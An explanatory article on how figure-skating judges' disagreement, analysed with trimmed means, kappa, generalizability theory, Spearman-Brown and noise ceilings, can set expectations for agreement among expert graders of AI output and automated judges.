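# Disagreement among skating judges as a measure of how far experts can agree about AI output

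## How skating panels and human graders of AI output produce their scores

In figure skating, a panel of trained judges decides the result by marking what they see. The judges watch the same performance at the same time and mark it under the same rulebook, but their marks regularly differ. The International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's governing body, publishes every mark from every judge.

Companies and researchers who build AI systems also ask people, sometimes professional writers, designers or doctors, to grade the stories, images and answers that a model produces. These graders differ, just as trained skating judges can disagree about the same jump. No published study seems to have applied a figure from skating to AI grading, so an estimate of how much agreement to expect from expert graders has to draw on separate findings. To compare those findings, it helps to know first how each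 kind of score is produced.

### The current skating system

A skater performs a short programme and a longer free skating programme, each made up of elements such as jumps, spins and step sequences. Two groups of officials score the programmes, as the ISU's *Sports Rules* page describes. A technical panel of three people, each from a different country, names every element as the skater performs it, with the help of slow-motion replay. If the three disagree, the majority decides. The element's name determines its base value, the points it earns for difficulty alone. The panel takes this value from a list that the ISU reissues every year.

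Up to nine judges score only the quality of the skating. Each judge gives every element a grade of execution (GOE), a whole number from -5 to +5. At the end, each judge also gives three component scores for the programme as a whole, from 0.25 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Composition covers how the programme fits together, presentation covers expression and response to the music, and skating skills covers control, flow and speed. Under the rules, judges must mark each skater against written criteria, not against the other skaters.

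The published spread in scores shows only part of the disagreement among officials. It leaves out any dispute about what the skater did, because the technical panel settles that by majority vote and all nine judges then work from the same call, which is named on their screens.

A computer combines the marks with a trimmed mean: for each element and each component it drops the highest and the lowest mark and averages the rest. The quadruple Lutz (a jump with four turns in the air) with which Shun Sato of Japan opened the free skating at the 2026 Winter Olympics shows the arithmetic. The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) for that event lists a base value of 11.50 and these nine marks:

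3, 2, 2, 4, 1, 3, 3, 2, 2

The seven marks left after removing the 4 and the 1 add up to 17 and average 2.43. Each GOE step on a jump like this is worth a tenth of the base value, or 1.15 points, so the panel's GOE is 2.43 × 1.15 = 2.79 points and the jump earns 11.50 + 2.79 = 14.29.

The two discarded marks were three steps apart. Sato would have received 16.10 points for the jump if the most generous judge had scored it alone, and 12.65 if the strictest had.

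The remaining elements are scored the same way, and Sato's twelve totaled 101.85 points. The three components averaged 8.36, 8.29 and 8.68 after trimming. The computer multiplies their sum by a fixed factor, 3.33 in the men's free skating, to keep the two halves of the score roughly in balance, which gave 84.35. Sato had no deductions (a fall takes off a further point), so his total was 186.20. Stephen Gogolev of Canada scored 186.37 in the same segment. Two skating judges commonly differ by one step on an element, and if one of the judges who gave Sato's opening jump a 2 had given it a 3, the two skaters would have tied on the free skating score.

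Trimming the highest and lowest marks protects the result from a stray mark. In the men's free skating at the 2026 World Championships, Nika Egadze of Georgia received eight composition marks between 6.75 and 8.25 and one of 0.25, the lowest the scale allows (ISU, *Judges Details per Skater*, 2026). The judge who gave the 0.25 gave him 7.00 and 7.25 for the other two components, so the low mark seems more likely to be a slip at the touch screen than an opinion. The trimmed mean was 7.43. A plain average would have been 6.72, which would have lowered his score by about 2.35 points after the 3.33 multiplier.

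Trimming gives only limited protection. The computer drops one mark at each end, so if two judges make the same low mistake, one of their marks still counts. It also trims each element separately, so a judge whose mark is dropped on one jump can count in full on the next. According to the statistics text *Trimmed Mean*, when marks follow a bell-shaped pattern without outliers, a trimmed mean is a slightly less efficient estimate than the plain average because it discards useful information.

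### Where the rules leave room to differ

How much judges differ depends a great deal on what they are marking. When Adam Siao Him Fa of France fell on his opening jump in the Olympic free skating, all nine judges gave it -5. Their marks for his choreographic sequence, a passage of freely designed movement across the ice later in the same programme, ranged from +1 to +5.

Skating judges sometimes agree mainly because the rules limit the marks they can give. U.S. Figure Skating's *SP Changes and Clarifications for GOE and PCS* explains that a jump in the short programme that does not meet the requirements must get -5. In its 2025–26 handbook for judges, the ISU (2025) works through the example of a fall inside a choreographic sequence and concludes that the only possible marks are -3, -4 and -5. Any agreement figure that pools all the elements of a competition therefore mixes marks that the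 rules nearly dictate with marks that rest on the judge's eye, which are more like opinions about a short story.

Recent changes let the rules determine even more of the score. Slater's *ISU tightens GOE rules and refines judging criteria* describes guidelines for the 2026–27 season that cap the grade of execution (GOE) when there is a visible error, so a judge can no longer offset a bad landing with the jump's good height and speed. Judges are also asked to separate the three components more clearly instead of letting one strong impression raise them all. The framework is otherwise the same. Slater's *ISU 2026-27 Scale of Values in Figure Skating* reports only small changes to the base values and some new choreographic elements.

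Judges' marks for falls already varied little, so the caps could not narrow them much. If the caps raise agreement, the effect should appear in marks for lesser errors such as two-footed landings, and judges will still disagree about clean elements. At a junior women's event in September 2026, Lia Cho of Canada landed a triple Lutz on which the technical panel called no error, and the judges' marks ranged from +2 to +4, according to the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) for the event.

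### Older rules behind older data

Much of the research on skating judges uses marks from the 6.0 system, which international judges used until 2004. Each judge gave two marks between 0 and 6.0, one for technical merit and one for presentation. These marks served only to rank the skaters, and the result came from the judges' rankings. A skater ranked first by five judges and second by four beat a rival ranked first by four and second by five, whatever the gaps in the marks. Judges also tended to hold back marks from early skaters to leave room for better ones later, so a 5.6 at the start of an evening could mean something different from a 5.6 at the end. Judges' rankings are therefore safer to compare in this data than their marks.

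The ISU replaced the 6.0 system after a judging scandal at the 2002 Olympics. Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* describes the first version of the new system, in which a computer picked nine of 12 anonymous judges at random and then dropped the highest and lowest marks. That version had five components, compared with three today. Until 2018 the GOE ran from -3 to +3. In the ISU's *Updated Scale of Values* for 2015–16, a double Axel is worth 3.3 points, and each GOE step changes that by half a point. Two judges are more likely to give the same mark on a scale with seven possible marks than on one with eleven, so a fall in exact agreement after 2018 would not by itself mean that judging had got worse.

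### How people grade AI output

People who grade AI output mostly work in one of three formats, and each has a rough counterpart on the ice.

With a rating scale, the grader scores one output at a time, for example from 1 to 7 for originality. This is close to a component score in skating and has the same weakness, because two people who think equally well of the same work may give it different numbers. Written descriptions of each number help somewhat, but graders still have to decide how original a story must be to count as "very original".

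In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two outputs that answer the same request and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to test models and also to train them, by rewarding the kind of output that people prefer. Only the order counts, as in the 6.0 system, so a grader's overall harshness doesn't affect the result. The choice doesn't record how far apart the two outputs were, so a choice between a fine poem and a broken one looks the same in the data as a choice between two poems that the grader could hardly tell apart.

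A rubric breaks the task into separate statements, and the grader marks each one as met or not met. The score is the number of statements met, often with more weight on the important ones. Some items resemble the technical panel's calls. Two careful readers will nearly always agree on whether a story stays under 800 words or reveals the narrator's lie before the last paragraph. "The ending feels earned" is also marked pass or fail, but it is still a question of taste, more like the choreographic sequence.

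Agreement percentages from different grading formats can't be compared directly, because graders agree by chance more often in some formats than in others. Two graders who choose at random will agree on about half of all pairwise comparisons, but they will give the same score on a 1-to-7 scale only about one time in seven.

Researchers collect these agreement figures partly to check the graders and their instructions, and partly to evaluate automated judges, which are language models or other programs that score outputs in place of a person. Human experts are slow and expensive, and a developer may want scores for many thousands of outputs. Researchers test an automated judge by having it grade the same sample as people and counting how often it agrees with a human. That rate should be compared with how often human experts agree with each other. If the program picks the same story as an expert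 in 68% of pairs, and two experts agree in only 70%, the program looks about as good as another expert. A developer who insisted on 95% would be requiring the program to match people more closely than people match one another.

This makes human agreement the standard, so the argument depends on correctly explaining why the humans disagree. If the 30% disagreement comes from hasty graders or vague instructions, it makes sense to fix those and measure again. If careful experts with the best possible instructions would still disagree as often, the measured level of agreement is close to a real limit.

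### Bias and noise, agreement and reliability

A score can be wrong because of bias or noise. Bias is a systematic departure from the score the rules call for. Noise is variation among marks for the same performance that neither the performance nor the rules explain. If a jump deserves exactly +2 and all nine judges give it +3, the panel has a bias and no noise. Marks that range from 0 to +4 but average +2 show noise without bias.

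Averaging reduces noise because high and low marks tend to cancel, which is the main reason for having nine judges instead of one. It does not reduce a bias that the whole panel shares. If every judge overrates a famous skater by the same amount, the spread of marks does not change, so detecting the bias requires an independent estimate of the correct score. A bias that only some judges hold, such as favouring skaters from their own country, does widen the spread. The raw spread on a published score sheet therefore includes some bias as well as noise, and it overstates the disagreement that no training could remove.

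Agreement and reliability are also easy to confuse. Agreement is how often or how closely two graders' scores for the same item match, or how often they put two items in the same order. Reliability is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the items. If one judge gives four skaters 8.50, 8.00, 7.50 and 7.00 for composition, and another gives each of them half a point less, the judges' exact agreement is zero, but they rank the skaters identically. They differ only in severity, a judge's steady tendency to mark everyone higher or lower than colleagues do. Apart from that constant half point, all the variation in their marks reflects differences between the skaters, so the marks are perfectly reliable as a guide to who was better.

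The half point does not change the order in a skating final, because every judge marks every skater and a strict judge lowers all the scores equally. AI grading projects often divide the outputs among many people, so a story that goes to the strict grader loses half a point by chance. The half point also matters if there is a fixed pass mark. At 7.50, one of the two judges passes three skaters and the other passes two.

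When two graders agree on most stories, it is easy to miss that they disagree about every failure. Suppose they check the same 100 AI-written stories against a single rubric item, and each fails five, but no story fails with both. They agree on 90 of the 100 stories, and all 90 are passes.

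## How a spread of scores becomes a ceiling on agreement

Those two graders agree on 90% of the stories, but they would have done slightly better by not reading them. If two graders each pass 95% of stories at random, both pass a given story with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both fail it with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so they agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that two graders could achieve above chance:

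kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the 100 stories, kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If each grader had failed half of the stories, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. For this reason, Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, warns against comparing kappas from studies in which graders use the categories at different rates.

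Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The chance figure is the disagreement there would be if all the marks were shuffled among the items. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing marks, and on a numerical scale it can count a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one. For the 100 stories, alpha is also about −0.05.

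A correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, and it can differ widely from the percentage of marks that match. In one of Stemler's examples, two judges give 80 people a 0 or a 1 and agree on 96% of them, yet their marks correlate at only 0.39 because nearly everyone gets a 0. In another, two judges mark 60 people from 0 to 4 and match on only 47%, but their marks correlate at 0.80. When they differ, it is by one point in all but three cases. The two measures also differ for real graders. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language models, two human raters' marks for 300 items correlated at 0.72. They matched exactly on 53% of the items and came within one point on 82%.

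None of these figures separates a strict judge from an inattentive one. Estimating how much disagreement would survive training requires that separation.

### The parts of a score

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, treats a score as a sum of parts. For one judge marking one performance on one occasion, the sum is:

mark = overall mean + quality + severity + private standard + occasion noise

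Suppose the average composition mark at an event is 7.50 and a judge gives one skater 7.25. The skater might be half a point better than average (+0.50), and the judge a quarter point stricter than the other judges (−0.25). The judge might also like this kind of programme less than the others do (−0.75), and might have been in a generous mood at that moment (+0.25).

Quality here means the average mark that a performance would receive across all qualified judges and occasions, minus the overall mean. A bias that the whole pool of judges shares therefore counts as quality. Quality also depends on who belongs to the pool. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan describes an investigator who accepts college instructors with doctorates in English as raters of essays. The results may be of little use to another investigator, who might want high school teachers as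 raters.

The last three parts of the sum correspond to three kinds of noise. *Noise*, which Sibony and Sunstein wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, illustrates them with two judges in the same courthouse. One judge may give longer sentences on average (level noise, or severity). The two may rank the same ten cases differently because each is softer on certain offences or defendants (pattern noise, or private standard). And a judge may sentence the same case differently when tired than after a good night's sleep (occasion noise).

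The book's equation groups these slightly differently. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) restates it as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², with occasion noise counted as part of pattern noise. The terms are squared because the variances of independent sources of noise add. If severity has a standard deviation of 0.3 marks and everything else combined has one of 0.4, the total standard deviation is 0.5 marks, not 0.7.

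### Why one mark per judge is not enough

When every judge marks every performance once, a performance's average across judges indicates its quality, and a judge's average across performances indicates severity. Subtracting both from a mark leaves a remainder that combines the judge's private standard with occasion noise. A judge who went half a point below expectation may dislike the style of the programme or may have looked down at the screen at the wrong moment, and a single mark isn't enough to tell which.

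The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a US professional body, calls this kind of difficulty "the problem of one". *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, from NCME, explains that a design with only one condition of some kind, such as one occasion, mixes together effects that the investigator wants to separate. More elaborate designs also have this problem. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) splits scores into 31 effects, but it has only one observation in each cell, so the most complex effect can't be separated from plain error.

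The remedy is to have the same judges mark the same items again. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces, and to rate them all again a week later. Half of the women followed their own taste. In their ratings of the art, differences between the artworks accounted for 15.9% of the variance, differences in the raters' general level for 13.2%, stable private taste for 46.5%, and error that did not repeat for 22.6%. A single session would have combined the last two into one figure, 69.1%.

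The other half rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. Private taste accounted for less of the variance in their ratings (38.2%) than in the first group's, and error accounted for more (31.1%), for a total of 69.3%. The two groups would have looked the same with only one session per person.

These percentages are weak evidence about trained judges, since the participants were mostly psychology students with no expertise in art. Repeated marking also overstates a rater's consistency if they remember last week's mark and repeat it.

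Repeated marks also allow a rough estimate of how much training could raise agreement. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, the same rater's two judgements of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62, while the judgements of two different raters correlated at 0.37. Under the model above, a rater's private standard raises the first correlation but not the second, so about 37% of the relevant variance is shared, 25% is private and 38% is occasion noise. If training replaced the private standards with a common one that varied as much between faces, agreement between raters could rise to 0.62. If it only removed the private standards, agreement would rise to 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.38), or 0.49. For judgements of a face's gender, where the two correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, there would be much less private variance for training to remove.

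### The reliability of one judge

In an invented competition, marks have a total variance of 1.00. Differences in quality contribute 0.80, severity contributes 0.10, and private standard and occasion noise together contribute the remaining 0.10.

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation. It has two main versions, which differ in whether severity counts as error:

consistency = quality ÷ (quality + rest) = 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89

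absolute agreement = quality ÷ (quality + severity + rest) = 0.80 ÷ 1.00 = 0.80

Consistency is the right version for a skating final, where a judge's severity doesn't change the order of the skaters. It is also the correlation to expect between two judges from this pool who mark the same performances. Absolute agreement is better when there is a fixed pass mark or when a project divides the items among graders.

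The choice between them matters more in some settings than in others. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences, and differences in how high the annotators rated overall made up 29.1% of the variance from random sources. But in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues found that adjusting every score for the grant reviewer's leniency or strictness reduced average disagreement by only about 1.5% at four Norwegian funders. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* treats severity as ambiguous, since a person who gives low ratings may find most voices unattractive or may just avoid the top of the scale.

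Where only rankings are usable, as with marks from skating's old 6.0 system, the usual measure is Kendall's W. Each judge ranks the performances, and the ranks for each performance are added up. If the judges agree, the totals spread far apart; if they don't, the totals bunch together. With m judges, n performances and no ties:

W = 12 × D ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

D is the sum of the squared distances between the skaters' rank totals and the average total. Suppose three judges rank four skaters. The first judge ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, the second 1, 3, 2, 4 and the third 2, 1, 3, 4. The rank totals are 4, 6, 8 and 12, their average is 7.5, and D is 35. W is then 420 ÷ 540, or 0.78.

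W runs from 0 to 1, but it overstates agreement when there are few judges. For m judges, the average correlation between pairs of rankings is (m × W − 1) ÷ (m − 1), which here is 0.67. A W of 0.50 corresponds to an average correlation of 0 with two judges and 0.44 with nine.

### What a panel adds

Averaging several judges leaves the differences in quality alone and divides the variance of independent noise by the number of judges. In the invented competition, the remaining noise of 0.10 shrinks to about 0.011 with nine judges, and consistency rises from 0.89 to 0.80 ÷ 0.811, or 0.99. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result directly from single-judge reliability:

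panel reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one judge and k is the number of judges. The formula is approximate for skating, which uses a trimmed mean instead of a plain average of the nine marks.

Under the formula, a large panel can be reliable even if its individual members are not. *PainterBench* (2026) cites a collection of drawings whose creativity scores had a reliability of 0.39 with a single rater and 0.84 with eight ratings per drawing. The difference was larger for Leder and colleagues' artworks, where pairs of raters correlated at only about 0.2 but the average ratings had a reliability of 0.92. That figure is Cronbach's alpha, which measures the consistency of the raters' average when every rater rates everything. A reliability of 0.92 can therefore come from raters who hardly agree with one another, and it means little without the size of the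 panel.

The formula also gives the number of reviewers needed to reach a chosen reliability. Single reviews at the Norwegian funders had reliabilities from 0.18 to 0.29, and Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that a funder would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach a panel reliability of 0.75.

All of this assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If judges influence one another, their errors are correlated, and averaging removes less of the error than the formula predicts. Their marks will also be closer together than they would otherwise be, which makes single-judge reliability look too high.

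Adding judges also doesn't reduce noise that all the judges share. In Brennan's example, people write essays on set prompts and raters mark them. True differences between writers have a variance of 0.25. Another 0.15 comes from writers doing better on some prompts than on others, 0.04 from raters favouring particular writers, and 0.12 from everything else that affects the order of the writers. With three prompts and two raters, the reliability of a writer's average is 0.74, or 0.68 if overall differences in prompt difficulty and rater severity count as error. With one prompt, it could not exceed 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.15), or 0.63, however many raters there were.

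A skating result concerns only the performance the judges saw, so it doesn't matter whether the skater usually does better. A comparison of two AI models is more like the essay test, because a hundred graders reading one story from each model will learn much more about the two stories than about the models. The comparison of models in the emoji ratings was weak. The choice of model explained only 0.7% of the total variation, and the reliability of the models' average scores was 0.34. Raising this to 0.80 with the same 290 sentences would take 27 annotators instead of three.

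### The square-root bound

Reliability also limits how well anything can predict a score. Any score is a stable part plus noise. If a prediction is made without knowledge of the noise, it can correlate with the score only through the stable part, and the noise dilutes that correlation:

correlation with the score = correlation with the stable part × √reliability

The correlation with the stable part can't exceed 1, so the correlation with the score can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. In the invented competition, that limit is √0.89, or 0.94, for one judge and 0.99 for the average of nine judges.

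The bound is higher than the correlation between two judges, which is 0.89, because both judges' marks contain noise and a perfect predictor's do not. The gap widens as reliability falls. Two raters of the drawings correlate at 0.39, but a perfect predictor could correlate with either of them at 0.62. Agreement between two experts is therefore a fair standard for another expert, but an automated judge could exceed it. A program whose own scores vary from run to run has a lower ceiling, which *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) takes to be the square root of the product of human reliability and the program's reliability.

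Adding ratings raises the ceiling. For ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) puts the ceiling at 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. A program that correlates with those ratings at 0.35 could be nearly perfect if each image has one rating, but quite poor if each has twenty.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the same bound without assuming that every item is equally noisy or has the same number of ratings. The method estimates the noise in each item's average from the spread of its ratings, subtracts the typical noise from the total variance, and takes the square root of the fraction of variance that remains. The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of rating. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice,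 so he split the raters of existing datasets in half. For 4,974 speech clips, the correlation estimated from one half was 0.80, and the actual correlation between the halves was also 0.80. For a set of film ratings, the estimate was 0.72 and the actual correlation was 0.73, while a standard intraclass correlation gave 0.90. Cumlin suspects that the intraclass correlation was too high because some films had five ratings and others had hundreds.

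Researchers use the word "ceiling" for two different quantities, both of which appear in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026). The leave-one-rater-out ceiling is the average correlation between one rater and the mean of all the others, which shows how closely a typical person agrees with the rest of the panel. The panel ceiling is the square root of the panel's reliability, which estimates how closely a perfect predictor would correlate with the panel's mean score.

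For panels of interchangeable judges, the leave-one-rater-out ceiling is roughly the square root of the product of one judge's reliability and the remaining panel's reliability. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) gives a more general formula with the same structure, in which the noise of the single measurement counts in full and averaging reduces the noise of the others. With nine judges in the invented competition, the leave-one-rater-out ceiling is √(0.89 × 0.98), or 0.94, and the panel ceiling is 0.99.

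The ceilings for a panel and for a single rater are often much further apart. When 80 trained raters scored the fluency of second-language speakers, the panel ceiling was 0.99, but a single rater could expect to correlate with the consensus at only about 0.60, according to *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026). A program that scored 0.70 on this task would do better than a typical rater but still be well short of perfect.

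With small panels, it matters that the average leaves out the judge being compared, because a judge's own mark agrees with itself and including it inflates the correlation. In the invented competition, the correlation between one judge and the panel average rises from 0.936 to 0.949 if the average includes that judge. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) calculates the figure both ways to give an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling. Wan and colleagues add that a model may occasionally exceed a measured ceiling by luck, because any real dataset is finite.

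### From correlations to pairs

People who compare AI outputs often pick the better of two, so it helps to convert a correlation into a rate of agreement on pairs. Take two performances at random and have two judges mark both. Each judge's preference depends on the difference between their two marks, and severity cancels out of that difference. If the marks follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the two judges' differences correlate at r, their consistency, and the judges put the pair in the same order with probability:

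1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The arcsine is in radians. At r = 0 the judges agree on half of the pairs, as they would by chance, and at r = 1 they agree on all. At the invented judges' r of 0.89, they agree on about 85%. Two separate panels of nine, each with a reliability of 0.99, would still disagree on about 5% of pairs.

Under the formula, high rates of agreement require very high consistency. Two experts who agree on 70% of pairs have a consistency of about 0.59, while agreement on 95% would need about 0.99. If two experts agree on 70% of pairs, the square-root bound implies that a perfect predictor could correlate with either one at √0.59, or 0.77, and would agree with that expert on about 78% of pairs.

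These conversions are approximate for real marks. Grades of execution are whole numbers, so a judge often gives two skaters the same mark, and the result then depends on how the analyst counts ties.

### Why the ceiling depends on the items

Now suppose the same judges mark a final in which the skaters are much closer in quality. Severity and the other noise still contribute 0.10 each to the variance, but differences in quality contribute 0.10 instead of 0.80.

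| | Mixed field | Close field |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Absolute agreement, one judge | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Consistency, one judge | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Consistency, nine judges | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Pairs that two judges order alike | 85% | 67% |
| Pairs that two panels of nine order alike | 95% | 86% |

The judges are just as careful as before, and their marks for any one performance are just as far apart. They agree on fewer pairs because more of the pairs are nearly equal, so a little noise can reverse their order. In the close field, it takes a panel of nine to do about as well as one judge did in the mixed field. This effect is called range restriction, and it means that the ceiling on agreement depends on the items being judged as well as on the judges.

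In the Norwegian grant reviews, for example, reviewers for the Foundation Dam differed from an application's average score by 0.54 points on a scale from 1 to 7, the least of the four funders. Reviewers for the Kavli Trust differed by 1.00, yet single-reviewer reliability was 0.26 at Kavli and only 0.18 at Dam. Dam's scores also had the narrowest spread, and Hesselberg and colleagues attribute its low reliability to this range restriction. They also caution that Kavli had only twelve reviewers.

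Splitting a dataset can have a similar effect. Cumlin's ceiling was 0.95 for 2,500 speech clips, but 0.82 for the clean clips alone and 0.70 for clips with bursts of distortion. A program that predicts speech quality correlated with the ratings at 0.87 overall and at 0.39 on the clips with bursts. The lower ceiling explains some of that drop, but the program also fell much further short of the ceiling on those clips.

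An investigator can also raise agreement by adding obviously bad items, without improving the judging. Experts will agree more often on a test that mixes broken poems with good ones than on a test of good poems only. As AI models improve and their outputs become more alike in quality, experts may agree less often even if they grade as carefully as ever.

Judges' noise, measured in marks, is more likely than their reliability to carry over from one event to another. If an analyst knows that the invented judges' noise has a variance of 0.10 once severity is set aside, they need only the spread in quality to calculate the ceiling for a new field of skaters. With a quality variance of 0.30, for example, consistency would be 0.75 and two judges would agree on 77% of pairs. But this assumes that judges are equally noisy about everything they mark, and Siao Him Fa's marks for a fall and for a choreographic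 sequence showed that skating judges are not.

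## How far skating judges agree

*Exploring Upper Limits of Reliability and Validity in Job Performance Ratings* (1978) describes how psychologists tried to find out how reliable and accurate workplace ratings could be under nearly ideal conditions. They wrote 16 scripts about people working as recruiting interviewers or managers, with each performance close to a level they had chosen in advance. They could then compare the ratings with those levels as well as with each other.

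Weekley and Gier applied the idea to working experts in *Ceilings in the Reliability and Validity of Performance Ratings* (1989), which appears to be the first study to use skating judges as a ceiling for expert raters. A skating panel offers similarly controlled conditions, but nobody sets the level of each performance in advance. Since nobody knows what mark a free dance deserved, studies of skating judges can measure how closely the judges agree but not how often they are right.

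### Reliability under the 6.0 system

*Using Generalizability Theory to Examine Scoring Reliability and Variability of Judging Panels* (Huang and Foote, 2011) analysed all four events of the 2004 World Championships, one of the last competitions under the 6.0 system. The generalizability coefficients, a measure of panel reliability, were 0.93 for both the men and the women, 0.99 for pairs and 0.98 for ice dancing.

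Those four similar figures imply quite different reliabilities for a single judge. If they describe an average of nine judges, working backwards with the Spearman-Brown formula gives a single-judge reliability of about 0.60 in the two singles events, 0.92 in pairs and 0.84 in ice dancing. Two judges would then agree on which of two competitors was better about 70% of the time in singles and 87% of the time in pairs. This gap could arise even if the singles judges were no worse, because the singles skaters may have been closer in ability (range restriction).

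In the singles events, differences between judges accounted for about 10% of the total variance, which Huang and Foote consider a serious concern. In a generalizability study, this share normally reflects how severely each judge marks overall. Under the 6.0 system, differences in severity could not have changed the results.

The highest reported correlations between skating judges are above 0.9, for both technical and artistic scores. Sato (2022), in *Improving reliability and validity in hip-hop dance assessment*, attributes them to Lockwood and colleagues (2005) and adds that the artistic scores were less reliable. Sato doesn't give the event or panel size. Without knowing how much the skaters differed in ability, it is hard to tell whether the correlations are high because the judges were careful or because the skaters were easy to rank.

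### How a Rasch model adjusts for severity

A correlation ignores severity, and the Rasch model tries to estimate it and take it out. The model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, places skaters, programmes and judges on one scale. For two neighbouring marks, say 5.6 and 5.7, it assumes that:

ln(chance of the higher mark ÷ chance of the lower mark) = skater's ability − programme's difficulty − judge's severity − difficulty of that step

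If the right-hand side is 1 for a certain skater and judge, the odds of the higher mark over the lower one are about 2.7 to 1. For a judge one unit stricter, the right-hand side is 0 and the odds are even. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and severities that make the actual marks most probable. A skater marked by strict judges gets a higher ability estimate than the raw average suggests. This adjustment is most useful when different judges mark different performances.

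*Figure Skating Fairness* (Looney, 1996) applied the Rasch model to the women's event at the 1994 Olympics, in which nine judges marked 27 skaters under the 6.0 system. Oksana Baiul of Ukraine won gold, ahead of Nancy Kerrigan of the United States and Chen Lu of China. The model put Kerrigan ahead of Baiul and left Chen third. *Objective measurement of figure skating performance* (1999), a fuller account of a Rasch analysis of the same event, concludes that idiosyncratic marks had biased the choice of the winner.

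Severity can't explain the change in the 1996 analysis, though. Looney turned the marks into rankings before fitting the model, as the rules of the time required. Judges who rank the same skaters all hand out the same set of places, so none can be stricter than another. When every judge has ranked every contender, a skater's Rasch ability depends only on the sum of those rankings. Kerrigan moved ahead because the model added up the rankings from both programmes, while the official method used the middle judge's ranking. Both methods are defensible ways to pick a winner, but they don't show which skater was better.

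Looney's results are more useful as a measure of agreement. Only five of the 459 rankings were clearly out of line with the model. All five were in the technical programme, and in each a judge had placed a weaker skater surprisingly high. A fit statistic, with an expected value of 1, compares how far the rankings strayed from the model's predictions with how far they should stray by chance. It was 1.3 for the technical programme, 0.5 for the free skating, and between 0.5 and 0.8 for most judges. Values that low mean that the rankings agreed more closely than they would with the chance variation assumed in the model. Looney attributes this to the judges' experience, their familiarity with the skaters and the pressure not to disagree. To the extent that pressure was the cause, the judges' agreement overstates their reliability.

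If judges give marks instead of rankings, a Rasch model would remove differences in their severity, but not the effects of private standards or occasion noise. It can still show which judge departed from the pattern, and on which skater. *Judging anomalies at the 2010 Olympics in men's figure skating* uses the model on the component scores of nine judges because an intraclass correlation summarises the whole panel and can't identify odd scoring by one judge.

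### One sheet of marks: the 2026 Olympic free dance

Readers can check most of these statistics against a single published sheet. In the ice dance event at the 2026 Winter Olympics, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 225.82 points to 224.39, according to NBC Olympics. Ice dancers skate a rhythm dance and a free dance, and the French pair won the free dance by 135.64 to 134.67.

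The ISU sheet for the free dance lists the marks of nine judges for 20 couples. The table shows the scores the top two couples would have received from each judge marking alone. Each score is the sum of the base values, the judge's GOE marks converted to points, and twice the total of the judge's three component scores.

| Judge | Fournier Beaudry and Cizeron | Chock and Bates | French lead |
|---|---|---|---|
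| 1 | 137.45 | 129.74 | 7.71 |
| 2 | 134.19 | 134.88 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 137.03 | 132.75 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 130.94 | 130.97 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 133.57 | 137.67 | −4.10 |
| 6 | 136.49 | 135.47 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 134.40 | 135.75 | −1.35 |
| 8 | 133.26 | 136.95 | −3.69 |
| 9 | 138.49 | 135.23 | 3.26 |

The judges' totals spanned 7.55 points for the winners and 7.93 for the American runners-up, while the official margin between the two couples was 0.97. Only four of the nine judges placed the winners first. The other five preferred the Americans, who would have won the free dance under the majority rule of the 6.0 system, although one of those five had them ahead by just 0.03 points.

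Judge 1 was the French judge, and the size of that lead set off a public dispute about favouritism. *ISU defends Olympic ice dance scoring after French judge's margin swings gold* (Skretta, 2026) reports that Chock and Bates would have won gold without that judge's scores. The ISU replied that "it is normal for there to be a range of scores" on any panel and that it had full confidence in the marks. *Chock and Bates say their near perfect skate felt like a win* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) says the other three judges who preferred the French couple did so by a slim margin. On the score sheet, those three judges had the couple ahead by 1.02, 3.26 and 4.28 points, each larger than the official margin.

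Trimming mark by mark widened the French couple's lead. Their official lead was 0.97 points, and a plain average of the nine totals would have made it 0.71.

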